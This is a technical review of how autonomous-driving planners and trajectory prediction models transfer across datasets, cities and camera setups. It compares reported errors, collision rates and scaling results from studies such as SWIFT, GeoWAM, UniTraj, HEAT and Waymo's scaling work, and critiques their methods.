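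Abouelazm and colleagues' planner starts from the car's measured speed and the navigation command. It generates 512 paths that the car could physically follow, grouped by maneuver, such as slowing down or turning. A network scores each path, and the planner blends the best-scoring paths within each group and picks the best blend. A plan therefore can't begin at a speed far from the car's own, which may explain much of the planner's advantage over SparseDrive-S. After one second, the new planner was 0.85 m off in Germany, compared with 2.38 m for SparseDrive-S.

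When the researchers trained the cost network only to assign lower costs to paths closer to the human driver's, the distance error in Germany was 2.36 m and the collision rate was 1.71%. Adding penalties for collisions and for leaving the road barely changed the distance error but cut the collision rate to 0.68%.

Even so, the network was much worse at telling safe candidates from unsafe ones in Germany. Given one of each from the same scene, it assigned the higher cost to the unsafe one 86% of the time on nuScenes and 63% of the time in Germany, compared with 50% for random guessing.

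Alpamayo 1.5, a vision-language planner with 10 billion parameters, stayed closest to the human path. It was trained on much broader data, but it also received 1.6 seconds of the car's past motion at ten readings a second. Since past motion is an effective shortcut in open-loop tests, the result doesn't show how much the broader training helped.

### New cameras in familiar cities

Moving from NAVSIM to nuScenes changes the car and its cameras more than the location. NAVSIM includes both nuScenes cities, so a planner trained on NAVSIM has already learned from left-hand and right-hand traffic.

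*GeoWAM* (Lu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) presents a planner that learns to predict the 3D shape of the scene over the next four seconds from recent camera images. It uses this forecast of where visible surfaces will be to plan a path. The idea is that driving depends much more on distances and movements than on colours and lighting.

GeoWAM learned to plan only from NAVSIM's paths. On nuScenes, its path was 1.28 m from the human path, and its collision rate was 0.24%. In a second version, Lu and colleagues pretrained the shape prediction on up to 832 hours of additional driving video, without using the recorded paths. With all 832 hours, the error fell to 0.89 m and the collision rate to 0.12%. They didn't report results for a GeoWAM trained on nuScenes, so it is unknown how much performance it lost by switching datasets.

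A planner can transfer poorly even when the cities are familiar. PWM, a planner that predicts future video, had an average error of 3.99 m in the same comparison. Its errors of 2.06, 3.91 and 6.00 m at one, two and three seconds are about what a constant speed error of 2 m/s would produce. Yet its collision rate was 0.36%, close to that of planners trained on nuScenes. A plan can be far too slow or too fast without overlapping the recorded position of another road user, so a low collision rate in an open-loop test is weak evidence of good driving.

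In *SWIFT*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) combine a large video network, which updates about once a second, with a small network that plans from the large network's latest output and the current images. They started from a publicly available video model and pretrained it on up to 10 million of their own driving clips. The table compares this pretrained version with one they also fine-tuned on the target dataset.

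| Test | Measure | Zero-shot | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | Average error at 1, 2 and 3 seconds | 0.89 m | 0.54 m |
| nuScenes | Collision rate | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Waymo end-to-end set | Rater Feedback Score | 7.78 | 8.27 |
| Waymo end-to-end set | Average error over 3 seconds | 1.34 m | 1.08 m |
| Waymo end-to-end set | Average error over 5 seconds | 2.88 m | 2.34 m |

The Waymo end-to-end dataset contains camera recordings and is separate from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. Its Rater Feedback Score reflects human preferences among possible paths, so it does not treat one recorded path as the only right answer. Fine-tuning raised SWIFT's score by 0.49 on the 478 public validation scenes.

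That gain is larger than it appears because the end-to-end and video-based planners that Wang and colleagues list for these scenes, excluding zero-shot results, score only between 7.91 and 8.29. Zero-shot SWIFT scores below all of them.

The gap also depends on how many candidate paths the planner generates per decision. The results above use eight. With only one, the zero-shot score fell to 7.56 and the fine-tuned score to 8.14, widening the gap to 0.59. The zero-shot planner's five-second error was 39% higher than the fine-tuned planner's with one candidate and 23% higher with eight.

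The difference in collision rates on nuScenes is too small to interpret, because 0.05% is three of the 6,019 test cases and 0.03% is about two. The zero-shot label may also not be strictly accurate for nuScenes. Both versions choose among 53 candidates using a scorer trained on the outcomes of plans in a training set. If that was nuScenes' training set, the zero-shot version had used information from the target dataset.

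### Why the recent gaps look smaller

On nuScenes, zero-shot SWIFT had 1.6 times the error of the fine-tuned version. In Singapore, the Boston-trained Swin planner had nearly seven times the error of the Singapore-trained version. The two tests differ in at least three ways, so SWIFT's smaller gap does not show that newer planners have largely solved the transfer problem.

The first difference between the planners is pretraining. The Swin planner learned to drive from about two hours of recordings, while GeoWAM had about 100 hours of planning data alone and SWIFT also used millions of other clips. The most direct evidence that scale helps comes from GeoWAM, where extra video reduced the error by 30% without adding any recorded paths. But GeoWAM's error was only 1.28 m even without that video, so something else must also explain the gap between it and the Swin planner.

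SWIFT's results suggest that training on general video may matter more than training on driving video. Without a scorer to choose among paths, SWIFT scored 71.4 on NAVSIM when trained from scratch and 88.5 when training started from the public video model. Adding ten million driving clips raised the score only to 90.7. Wang and colleagues report this comparison only for NAVSIM, so it doesn't show what helped on Waymo or nuScenes.

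GeoWAM's training data also included both test cities, whereas the Swin planner's had no recordings from Singapore and none of left-hand traffic. Wang and colleagues don't give the locations of SWIFT's clips, so nobody outside the company can tell whether they include the test cities. The large losses on the German recordings fit the idea that overlap between training and test locations matters, but those planners also had far less pretraining than SWIFT.

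Finally, the studies use different measures. Abouelazm and colleagues list an error of 0.76 m on nuScenes for UniAD, an older planner, while Lu and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both list 1.03 m, so errors in metres are not directly comparable between papers. Waymo's rater score is even harder to compare, because a half-point gap can't be converted into metres or collisions.

Researchers could separate the effect of pretraining from that of overlap between training and test cities by training four versions of GeoWAM. Two would use all of NAVSIM and two only its Las Vegas and Pittsburgh recordings, with one of each pair also trained on the 832 hours of extra video. All four would need equal amounts of planning data, and the extra video would have to exclude Boston and Singapore. Testing them on nuScenes, alongside a version trained on nuScenes, would show how much each factor reduces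 the performance loss. Researchers would need to report the Boston results separately, because dropping Singapore also removes left-hand traffic from the training data.

To isolate the effect of the cameras, researchers could train a planner on NAVSIM's Boston recordings, test it on nuScenes' Boston recordings, and compare it with a version trained on the nuScenes recordings. The city and its traffic rules would stay the same while the car and camera layout changed. Training each version several times would show whether the differences exceed chance, and a closed-loop test with realistic images would show whether the errors in metres lead to worse driving.

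## Cross-dataset tests of trajectory prediction models

Research on trajectory prediction, which forecasts where other vehicles will go, compares models trained on other datasets with models trained on the target dataset. Most transfer tests of planners lack this comparison.

### How forecasting differs from planning

Prediction models and object-level planners receive nearly the same input and use similar networks, mostly transformers trained on recorded driving. In a conventional self-driving system, the planner uses the prediction model's forecasts to keep clear of other traffic.

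Unlike a planner, a prediction model isn't given the car's route. A car approaching a junction may turn or go straight, so the model usually outputs six candidate paths with a probability for each. Most tests score only the candidate closest to the recorded path. The tests are also open-loop, so a bad forecast doesn't affect what happens next. Yao (2026), in *Long-term Traffic Scene Prediction via Polynomial Representations in Autonomous Driving*, notes that a self-driving car's plan changes what other drivers do, an effect the standard benchmarks leave out.

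### Transfer between nuScenes, Argoverse 2 and Waymo

In 2024, Feng and colleagues used their UniTraj software to train three models on each of three datasets and test each trained model on all three datasets. The models were AutoBot (1.5 million parameters), Wayformer (16.5 million) and MTR (60.1 million). They used only vehicle data, and the models had to forecast six seconds of motion from the previous two seconds.

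The error is the distance from the vehicle's true final position to the endpoint of the closest candidate, plus a penalty of (1 − p)², where p is the probability the model gave that candidate. If the closest candidate ends 2 metres away and had a probability of 40%, the error is 2 + 0.36 = 2.36.

| Model | Trained on | Tested on nuScenes | Tested on Argoverse 2 | Tested on Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
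| MTR | nuScenes | 2.86 | 4.50 | 7.38 |
| MTR | Argoverse 2 | 3.72 | 2.08 | 4.68 |
| MTR | Waymo | 3.10 | 3.63 | 2.13 |
| MTR | All three | 2.27 | 1.99 | 2.13 |
| Wayformer | nuScenes | 3.06 | 4.68 | 7.16 |
| Wayformer | Argoverse 2 | 3.69 | 2.38 | 4.80 |
| Wayformer | Waymo | 3.12 | 3.60 | 2.10 |
| Wayformer | All three | 2.32 | 2.12 | 2.09 |
| AutoBot | nuScenes | 3.36 | 4.48 | 6.89 |
| AutoBot | Argoverse 2 | 4.35 | 2.51 | 4.43 |
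| AutoBot | Waymo | 3.73 | 3.23 | 2.47 |
| AutoBot | All three | 3.07 | 2.54 | 2.47 |

Among models trained on a single dataset, the one trained on the same dataset it was tested on always did best, but its advantage varied widely. On nuScenes, MTR trained on Waymo had an error 8% higher than MTR trained on nuScenes. On Waymo, MTR trained on nuScenes had 3.5 times the error of MTR trained on Waymo. Waymo supplied 1.8 million training trajectories and nuScenes 32,000, but even the Waymo-trained model had a 75% higher error on Argoverse 2 than a model trained on a tenth as many Argoverse 2 trajectories.

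AutoBot, the smallest model, had the highest error on every dataset when the models were trained on that dataset, but the lowest error in four of the six tests where they were trained on one dataset and tested on another.

Pooling the three datasets helped most on nuScenes, where it cut MTR's error by 21%. This version of MTR ranked first among public methods on the nuScenes leaderboard, with an average error of 0.96 m, compared with 1.02 m for the previous best. Results on Waymo hardly changed, probably because Waymo already made up 89% of the pooled data. All three test sets came from datasets in the pool, so these figures don't show whether pooling helps on a fourth dataset.

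### Size and diversity

To separate the effect of dataset size from that of diversity, Feng and colleagues trained separate AutoBot models on 30,000 trajectories from each dataset. The model trained on Waymo still transferred best. On Argoverse 2, its error was 4.04, compared with 4.48 for the model trained on nuScenes. On nuScenes, its error was 4.42, compared with 4.67 for the model trained on Argoverse 2.

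Feng and colleagues attribute Waymo's advantage to its diversity. It has more turns, and a smaller share of its vehicles simply continue their past motion. To measure this, they compared each vehicle's true final position with one extrapolated from its past motion. The easiest category, where the two differ by up to 10, contains about 24% of trajectories in Waymo, 42% in nuScenes and 46% in Argoverse 2.

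Repetition in nuScenes may explain why models trained on it transfer less well than models trained on Argoverse 2. nuScenes contains only 5.5 hours of driving, so many of its 30,000 trajectories must come from the same few streets and moments. The share of easy cases can't explain the difference, since it is larger in Argoverse 2.

The size of the training set also affects error on other datasets. When AutoBot was trained on all the Waymo data instead of 30,000 trajectories, a sixtyfold increase, its error fell from 4.04 to 3.23 on Argoverse 2 and from 4.42 to 3.73 on nuScenes. Versions trained on all of the target dataset's own data still had lower errors, 2.51 on Argoverse 2 and 3.36 on nuScenes.

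The gains from pooling also fit the idea that variety helps with rare situations. On nuScenes, pooling reduced MTR's error from 8.13 to 2.98 for right U-turns, but only from 2.58 to 2.31 for vehicles going straight. It barely reduced the error for the trajectories that were hardest to extrapolate (4.25 to 4.20).

After AutoBot was trained on 30,000 Waymo trajectories, fine-tuning it on Argoverse 2 improved its performance on Argoverse 2 by 0.92 but worsened its performance on Waymo by 0.52.

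### Transfer between cities within nuPlan

Feng and colleagues compared three cities within nuPlan by training AutoBot on 10,000 samples from each. Comparing cities within one dataset avoids most labelling differences.

| Trained on | Tested on Pittsburgh | Tested on Boston | Tested on Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh | 2.4 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Boston | 4.1 | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| Singapore | 4.9 | 3.5 | 2.1 |

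The losses remained. The model trained on Singapore's left-hand traffic did worst in both American cities, as theory predicts. But compared with the local model in each city, the Boston model lost more in Pittsburgh than in Singapore, so which side of the road people drive on can't be the only important difference.

### Representing movement with polynomials

In *Improving Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving via Polynomial Representations*, Yao, Yan and colleagues (2024) tested whether a simpler description of movement helps models transfer from Argoverse 2 to Waymo. To make the task the same on both datasets, they gave the models 5 seconds of past motion, instead of Waymo's usual 1.1, and scored only the next 4.1 seconds because Waymo's scenes last 9.1. They also removed lane boundaries and junction labels, which are missing or incomplete in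 Waymo, and scored one fully observed road user per scene, never the recording car.

Most models receive a movement as a list of positions, which a polynomial can replace with a formula. If a car starts at 10 m/s and accelerates steadily at 1 m/s², it covers 10t + 0.5t² metres in t seconds, so two coefficients describe the movement. Real movements need more terms. Yao and colleagues describe five seconds of past motion with a fifth-degree polynomial, which has six coefficients for each of the two coordinates, or 12 numbers instead of the 100 in a list of 50 positions. The curve is too smooth to follow small measurement errors, so the network has less opportunity to learn the noise of a particular dataset.

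The model also represents lanes and forecasts as polynomials. Its network outputs a vehicle's position, velocity and acceleration three and six seconds ahead. Together with the current position, these values give seven conditions per coordinate, exactly enough to determine the seven coefficients of a sixth-degree polynomial.

The resulting model, EP, has about 345,000 parameters, compared with 7.6 million for QCNet and 1.9 million for Forecast-MAE, two established models that use lists of positions. One version, EP-Q, learns to forecast every road user in the scene equally, as QCNet does. The other, EP-F, concentrates on the road user whose forecast counts toward the test score, as Forecast-MAE does.

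All the models were trained on Argoverse 2, where EP-Q was the least accurate. Its most probable forecast ended on average 2.83 m from the true position, compared with 2.30 m for QCNet and 2.46 m for Forecast-MAE. On Waymo, EP-Q had the lowest error, 2.94 m, while QCNet's rose to 3.37 m and Forecast-MAE's to 4.34 m. When scored on the best of six candidate forecasts, however, QCNet stayed ahead on both datasets.

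The polynomials only partly explain EP-Q's success. Without training on the other road users, EP's final error on Waymo was 3.56 m, and QCNet's was 4.32 m. Small size alone doesn't explain it either, because versions of QCNet and Forecast-MAE cut to a similar size still lost more performance than EP. Adding mirrored scenes to EP-F's training slightly reduced its final error on Argoverse 2, from 2.56 to 2.50 m, but raised it on Waymo from 3.45 to 3.53 m. Mirroring produces left-hand traffic, which neither dataset contains.

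### Training on Waymo instead

Yao, Goehring and Reichardt (2025), in *Beyond In-Distribution Performance*, reversed the experiment. They expected Waymo's larger training set (472,000 samples against 200,000) to make the models more robust. The table gives the final error, in metres, of the best of six candidate trajectories in both studies.

| Model | Argoverse 2 → Argoverse 2 | Argoverse 2 → Waymo | Waymo → Waymo | Waymo → Argoverse 2 |
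|---|---|---|---|---|
| QCNet | 0.70 | 1.02 | 0.70 | 1.21 |
| Forecast-MAE | 0.79 | 1.54 | 0.83 | 1.37 |
| EP-F | 0.87 | 1.38 | 0.83 | 1.33 |
| EP-Q | 0.92 | 1.15 | 0.80 | 1.20 |

EP-Q again had the lowest error on the new dataset, but only narrowly. Its error rose by 49% when it was trained on Waymo and tested on Argoverse 2, and by 25% in the other direction. The researchers concluded that models trained on Waymo generalise poorly, and suggested two possible reasons. Argoverse 2's labels are noisier, and the Waymo-trained models were given five seconds of past motion, which may have included the difficult manoeuvres they would otherwise have had to forecast.

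Comparing the transferred models with locally trained ones gives the opposite result for three of the four models. The Waymo-trained EP-Q had a 30% higher error on Argoverse 2 than the locally trained version, while the Argoverse-trained EP-Q had a 43% higher error on Waymo. Only QCNet lost more when it moved from Waymo, where the researchers had simplified its input because of a memory shortage. The comparison is rough because the Argoverse versions trained on six-second forecasts and the Waymo versions on 4.1-second ones, which probably favours the Waymo versions. Still, the results don't establish that Waymo is a poor source of training data, and they fit UniTraj's finding that it is a relatively good one.

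### Larger and more controlled tests

In *Unveiling Transferability in Trajectory Prediction via Latent Scene Embeddings*, Westny, Axelsson and colleagues (2026) trained a small version of QCNet on each of 24 datasets and tested it on the other 23, for a total of 552 transfers. They also trained a separate network to compress every scene into 32 numbers, and measured how well the scenes in one dataset cover those in another.

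Poorer coverage went with larger forecasting errors, with a rank correlation of 0.81 (1 would be a perfect match). Using average speed alone gave a correlation of 0.62. The measure also reproduces UniTraj's asymmetry, since Waymo covers nuScenes far better than the reverse. But five of the 24 datasets contain only pedestrians, so about a third of the transfers are between a pedestrian-only dataset and one that includes other traffic. Those pairs are easy to identify as poor matches, so the correlation among ordinary driving datasets may be lower.

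Models can also lose performance within a single dataset. In *ControlledShifts*, Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) withheld from training the Waymo scenes with the most road users irrelevant to the self-driving car, then removed the irrelevant road users before testing. Four transformer models had 20% to 23% higher errors on these scenes than on ordinary ones. With a random split, the difference was about 1%. A simple model that received neither the map nor other road users also had an 11% higher error on the withheld scenes, so part of the increase probably comes from those scenes being harder.

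Trajectory prediction models still lose a lot of accuracy in entirely new places. *COTTA* (Park, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested QCNet, trained on Argoverse 2, in two South Korean cities. Its final error was 1.46 m without further training and 0.44 m after fine-tuning part of the network. In *CAMNet* (2025), models trained on Argoverse 2 did worse than a constant-velocity formula on a new dataset without maps.

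Broader training appears to help. In *Closing the Loop*, Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025) trained models on pooled data from nuScenes, Argoverse 2, Waymo and Shifts, then tested them on nuPlan. Wayformer's average error was 0.57 m on nuPlan, compared with 0.50 m on held-out data from the pool. However, most of the places were familiar, because Las Vegas is the only nuPlan city missing from both nuScenes and Argoverse 2. To avoid such an overlap, *A Generalizable Physics-guided Causal Model for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Driving* (2026) used only nuPlan's Pittsburgh scenes to train the models it tested on nuScenes.

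### What carries over to planners

Differences in maps, tracks and road layouts should affect object-level planners too, because they take the same kind of input as trajectory prediction models. Varied training data probably helps them as well, which is consistent with the experiments in which reinforcement learning agents trained on Waymo lost little performance on nuPlan.

The rankings of models are less likely to carry over to planning. A planner has to choose one path, whereas best-of-six scoring doesn't penalize a model for giving the right path a low probability. Whether EP-Q or QCNet came first on Waymo depended on which measure was used. Better forecasts also don't always improve a planner that uses them. In 50 interactive nuPlan scenes, Bouzidi and colleagues found that a planner using only the most probable forecast scored 0.70 out of 1 both with MTR and with a simple extrapolation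 of each vehicle's motion. A planner that prepared for several possible futures scored 0.82 with MTR and 0.75 with the extrapolation.

Forecasting tests may also understate the effect of unfamiliar traffic rules, because a vehicle's real past motion shows the model which side of the road the vehicle is on. A model can reasonably forecast by continuing that motion, but relying on the same shortcut can make a planner drive worse.

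Simulated training data may be more useful for planning than for forecasting. Feng and colleagues trained AutoBot on 30,000 computer-generated scenes, and its error on nuScenes was 14.35, compared with 3.55 after training on real data. The self-play planner scored well on nuPlan without training on any recorded driving. The two simulators differ greatly, but so do the tasks. Unlike a forecast, which is right only if it matches what a person did, a plan can be safe even if no human would drive that way.

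## Training planners on several datasets together

If a dataset lacks situations a planner will encounter elsewhere, an obvious remedy is to pool it with other datasets, which means training one model on all of them together. In the UniTraj study of trajectory prediction, pooling helped most on the smallest dataset in the pool. Results for planners have been more mixed, and several planners performed much worse with pooling.

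### Obstacles to pooling

Datasets differ greatly in size. Zhu and colleagues pooled 190,000 training samples from Argoverse 2, 35,000 from Waymo and 20,000 from nuScenes. With random sampling, 78% of the samples the planner trains on would come from Argoverse 2. To reduce this imbalance, researchers can train on only part of the largest dataset, which wastes data, or pick scenes instead of pooling whole datasets. *Impromptu VLA* (Chi, Gao and colleagues, 2025) is an example of the second approach, with about 80,000 clips of four kinds of unusual situation selected from eight public datasets.

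Camera-based planners also need a common image input, but nuScenes has six cameras, while NAVSIM and Waymo's end-to-end dataset have eight. Missing labels are harder to work around. Many camera-based planners learn to detect vehicles and lanes as well as to plan, which requires labelled examples, but Waymo's end-to-end dataset has only images and the car's path. Researchers have to drop detection or generate the labels with another model.

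Driving rules can also conflict, as with the planner trained on both left-hand and right-hand traffic. Besides adding a city label, Zhu and colleagues tried federated learning, in which each city trains its own copy of the planner and a server repeatedly merges the copies. The part of the network that represents the city stays local. This gave an average error of 0.98 m over 11 cities, compared with 1.05 m for training on all the data in one place. The error fell from 1.03 to 0.82 m in Singapore but rose from 1.16 to 1.50 m in Austin.

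### HEAT: grouping scenes by the path driven

In *HEAT*, Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained one camera-based planner on nuScenes, NAVSIM and a tenth of Waymo's end-to-end dataset, limiting Waymo's share so that it would not dominate. They added two blank images to each nuScenes example to bring the total to eight views.

Their idea is that two scenes can look very different and still require the same manoeuvre. A gentle left turn in Las Vegas and one in San Francisco should therefore produce similar features inside the network. Training has three stages:

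1. **Learn how scenes change.** A world model, which is a network that predicts what comes next, receives features of the current camera images and the path the human went on to drive. It predicts the features of the next images. To make the features useful for planning, the network also has to predict the path from them.
2. **Group the scenes by path.** A clustering algorithm sorts the recorded paths from all three datasets into 18 groups, regardless of where they come from. For each group, the program stores the average image features, called a prototype, and the average of the features that combine images with paths, called an action memory.
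3. **Train the planner.** A new network learns to plan from images. Training pulls its image features towards the prototype of the scene's group and away from the other 17. The network makes a first guess at the path, retrieves the most relevant parts of the action memory, and uses them to correct the guess.

After training, the planner still uses the action memory but no longer needs the world model. Its inputs don't include the city or its traffic rules, so it has to infer from the images which side of the road to drive on.

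The table gives scores on NAVSIM. The base network is HEAT without the prototypes and action memory.

| Planner | Trained on NAVSIM alone | Trained on all three datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Latent TransFuser | 83.8 | 55.6 |
| BEVPlanner++ | 79.0 | 69.6 |
| LAW | 84.6 | 72.3 |
| HEAT, base network | 83.2 | 71.4 |
| HEAT, complete | Not reported | 85.2 |

Simply pooling the datasets made every planner worse on NAVSIM. Latent TransFuser fell below 65.6, the score of a network without cameras in the original NAVSIM tests, mainly because its progress sub-score dropped from 79.0 to 36.4. BEVPlanner++ and LAW were also less accurate on nuScenes than versions trained only on that dataset.

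HEAT's two additions recovered the loss. The pooled planner scored 78.0 with only one of them and 82.8 with only the other. Grouping scenes by path seems to matter, since the complete planner scored 72.3 with all the scenes in one group, 78.8 with three groups and 84.8 with six. Adding more groups beyond six made little difference.

Cho and colleagues also conclude that adding nuScenes and Waymo data helped on NAVSIM, because the complete HEAT planner, trained on all three datasets, scored two points higher than the base network trained on NAVSIM alone. But the two planners also differ in design, and HEAT's additions to the base network might have raised the score just as much without the other datasets. Training the complete HEAT planner on NAVSIM alone would test this.

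Pooling reduced the base network's errors on the other two datasets, from 5.98 to 0.90 m on nuScenes and from 6.43 to 2.48 m on Waymo. The complete planner's errors were 0.35 and 0.68 m, respectively. These gains come from training on the datasets used in the test, so they aren't evidence of transfer. Cho and colleagues leave unseen datasets to future work.

### Remembered streets in NAVSIM

A higher NAVSIM score is also weak evidence of better driving in new places. Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026) found in *Don't Test Where You Trained* that 89.6% of NAVSIM's test scenes lie within 4 metres of a training scene. They made a new split with separate training and test areas, trained planners on the original and new splits, and compared them on 7,941 scenes that none of the planners had trained on. The planners trained on the original split had often learned from other drives through the places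 in those scenes.

Without that advantage, DiffusionDrive scored 6.1 points lower, Latent TransFuser 3.8 and DrivoR 3.4. A network without cameras or lidar, which cannot recognise a place, lost only 1.5 points. DiffusionDrive's score fell by 6.9 points where an original training drive had passed within 5 metres in the same direction, and by 0.7 points elsewhere. Some planners trained on the original split predicted roads outside the cameras' view.

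Researchers disagree about how much it matters to leave a city out of the training data. Poh and colleagues cite an earlier study in which removing Pittsburgh did not hurt DrivoR in a test with partly re-rendered scenes. On recorded scenes, they found that removing Pittsburgh lowered the scores of DiffusionDrive and Latent TransFuser by about 11 points in Pittsburgh and by less than one point in the other cities.

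HEAT's two-point gain is small enough that better memory of familiar streets could explain it. Its base network lost 12 points through simple pooling of the datasets, and weaker memory alone probably doesn't explain a drop that large.

### Vision-language planners on unfamiliar cars

In *Towards Zero-Shot Transfer Across Embodiments For Driving VLAs*, Azevedo, Sabatini and colleagues (2026) trained planners on several datasets together and tested them on others. They adapted Qwen 3.5 2B, a model pretrained on images and text, to plan from three front cameras, the car's past motion and, where available, a navigation instruction. The model outputs the planned path as text, with one pair of coordinates for each second.

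Versions of the planner were trained on Waymo's end-to-end dataset alone, on Waymo and NAVSIM, and on those two plus nuScenes-QA. nuScenes-QA contains questions and answers about nuScenes images, so it adds new cameras and streets but no recorded paths to imitate. The main zero-shot test used 1,000 clips from NVIDIA's Physical AI driving dataset.

A vision-language model may recognise a van in an unfamiliar camera view but misjudge where it is. Azevedo and colleagues therefore added a training task, BEV-Forcing, in which a small extra network has to draw a bird's-eye-view map of nearby vehicles from the planner's image features. An existing model, SimpleBEV, supplies the target maps, so the task needs no human labels. Training minimises a combined error:

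total error = error in the written path or answer + λ × error in the vehicle map

Here λ sets the weight of the map task. The extra network is kept simple so that the image features themselves have to contain the vehicles' positions. A more capable version gave worse plans, with an average error of 1.81 m on the NVIDIA clips, compared with 1.73 m for the simple one. The planner doesn't need the extra network after training.

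When the planner trained only on Waymo, the map task cut its average error on the NVIDIA clips by 10.1%. Adding NAVSIM and then nuScenes-QA also reduced the error substantially, but the map task then reduced it by less. The gains from the added datasets and the map task also overlap on KITScenes LongTail, a dataset of rare driving situations. Its score compares a plan with several paths that people have rated, and higher is better. The table gives its validation results.

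| Training data | Without the map task | With the map task |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 3.90 | 4.64 |
| Waymo, NAVSIM and nuScenes-QA | 5.13 | 4.84 |

Adding the map task to training on Waymo alone raised the score by 0.74, and adding the extra data instead raised it by 1.23. Using both gave 4.84, which is lower than with the extra data alone and below the 5.87 expected if the gains were independent. One possible explanation is that training on several camera layouts already teaches the planner to judge positions in a way that doesn't depend on one layout. The map task still helped on the separate KITScenes test set when the planner trained on Waymo and NAVSIM, raising the score from 4.62 to 5.15.

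Adding other datasets did not always improve planning on Waymo itself. Without the map task, the average error at the end of the planned path rose from 5.95 to 6.02 m when NAVSIM was added, then fell to 5.85 m with nuScenes-QA. Azevedo and colleagues suggest that learning to plan had weakened the model's general understanding of scenes. Its accuracy on nuScenes-QA questions was 29.2% before any driving training, 11.1% after training on Waymo, and 7.0% after training on Waymo and NAVSIM. Training on such questions raised it to 60.2%.

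The zero-shot gains may not come from the variety of cars and cameras alone. Each version passed through its training data once, so every added dataset also increased the number of examples and training steps. Adding the same number of Waymo examples instead might have produced part of the gain. Adding nuScenes-QA also changed the kind of training, because it consists of language tasks. Because these are open-loop tests of a planner that receives its own past motion, they don't show how well it would drive.

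### Geographic diversity against data volume

*Geographic Diversity Beats Data Volume for Cross-Domain Generalization* (Jaiswal, 2026) kept the number of training examples equal whether they came from one dataset or two. The study trained world models on 63,000 scenarios, either all from nuPlan or drawn at random from nuPlan and Argoverse 2 combined. It then tested both types of model on 24,988 Argoverse 2 scenarios withheld from training.

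The models do not plan. Each receives the movements of the ego vehicle and the 20 nearest road users over 50 time steps. One network turns the first 30 steps into a list of 512 numbers, and a second predicts the list that describes the remaining 20. A slowly updated copy of the first network computes the actual list from those 20 steps. The "surprise" score is the average squared difference:

surprise = (1/512) × sum of (predicted number − actual number)²

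| Training data | Scenarios | Surprise on Argoverse 2 | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuPlan | 63,000 | 0.273 | 3 |
| nuPlan and Argoverse 2 | 63,000 | 0.228 | 3 |
| Argoverse 2 | 200,000 | 0.264 | 1 |
| nuPlan and Argoverse 2 | 263,000 | 0.236 | 3 |

Training on the mixed data reduced surprise by 16.5% compared with training on the same amount of nuPlan data. Jaiswal concludes that geographic diversity caused the improvement, but similarity to the test set could explain all of it. About three-quarters of the combined pool came from Argoverse 2, the dataset used in the test, so the mixed model had trained on roughly 48,000 Argoverse 2 scenarios and the nuPlan model had trained on none.

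The model trained only on Argoverse 2 should help separate the two explanations, because its training data was the most similar to the test set. It still had a higher surprise score than the mixed models. However, this result comes from a single run in which training became unstable, and Jaiswal advises against treating it as robust.

The geographic labels are also doubtful. Jaiswal counts nuPlan as one geography, although it covers four cities on two continents. Jaiswal also describes the Argoverse 2 scenarios as coming from Miami and Austin, but the study used about 225,000 of that dataset's 250,000 scenarios, which Wilson and colleagues collected in six cities. One of those cities, Pittsburgh, is also in nuPlan.

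Surprise scores from different models may not be comparable, since each model's score is calculated from its own internal numbers. If one model's numbers were half as large as another's, its surprise would be a quarter as high for equally good predictions. A planner trained on the same mixtures and tested in closed loop would give more direct evidence.

Keswani and Bhattacharyya found that some agents trained on Waymo beat their nuPlan-trained counterparts on nuPlan. This is a better hint that variety in the training data can matter more than similarity to the test data, though they trained no agents on a mixture of the two datasets.

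### More data from the same source

The alternative to pooling datasets is to collect more data of the same kind. In an early large example, *Generalizing Motion Planners with Mixture of Experts for Autonomous Driving*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained StateTransformer-2 on over seven million nuPlan scenes, when earlier planners typically used about one million. The largest version they tested in closed loop, with 800 million parameters, scored 93.9 on Val14 in non-reactive traffic. It scored 46.0 on interPlan's rare situations, compared with 30.5 for PlanTF.

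These results don't isolate the effect of the extra scenes. StateTransformer-2 has a different network from PlanTF and chooses among 21 candidate paths by scoring them the same way PDM-Closed does. With the data unchanged, enlarging the network from 100 million to 800 million parameters raised the interPlan score from 42.1 to 46.0. Sun and colleagues also trained smaller versions on up to a billion samples from the carmaker Li Auto's fleet. Open-loop error kept falling as data and model size grew, but Sun and colleagues did not test those models on another company's data.

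Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, measured the effect of volume more directly. They trained a camera-based planner on between 16 and 8,192 hours of NVIDIA's recordings from more than ten countries. Training and test areas did not overlap, so remembered streets could not raise the results. For their smaller network, with one camera, the error at the end of a three-second path followed this curve:

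relative error = 0.543 + 1.358 × hours^(−0.396)

Errors are scaled so that the error with 16 hours of data is 1. At 8,192 hours the formula gives 0.581, and doubling the data again would reduce it only to 0.572. The formula can't go below 0.543, so even unlimited data would cut the error at 8,192 hours by less than 7%. Naumann and colleagues estimate that a 1% improvement beyond 8,192 hours would take about 4,000 more hours, a 3% improvement 29,000 and a 5% improvement 273,000. A larger network matched the smaller one's best result with about 3,000 hours, so part of the limit came from the smaller network.

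Naumann and colleagues also tested the planners in closed loop on two simulated highway routes with little traffic. The average distance the car drove before leaving the road stopped improving at about 1 km, after 256 hours of training data. Larger planning networks and altered training images did not help. The researchers attribute this partly to the planner's lack of training in recovering from its own errors.

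*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025), a larger study at Waymo, used 447,000 hours of human driving and 84 object-level models with up to 118 million parameters. Both open-loop errors and closed-loop failures kept falling as computing power increased. A simulation counted as a failure if the planner caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver. Under the study's formulas, ten times the computing power should go to a model about 4.3 times as large, trained on 2.8 times as many examples.

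The two studies differ too much to show why only one reached a plateau. Waymo's planner received tracked road users instead of images, generated 128 possible paths at each step, and was made larger as its training data increased. Generating several possible paths may help avoid a plateau. *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026) compares two planners in the CARLA simulator. Gains slowed after about 8,000 training scenes for the planner that outputs a single path, but not for the one that uses denoising steps. None of these experiments shows how a planner would perform with another company's cameras or labels.

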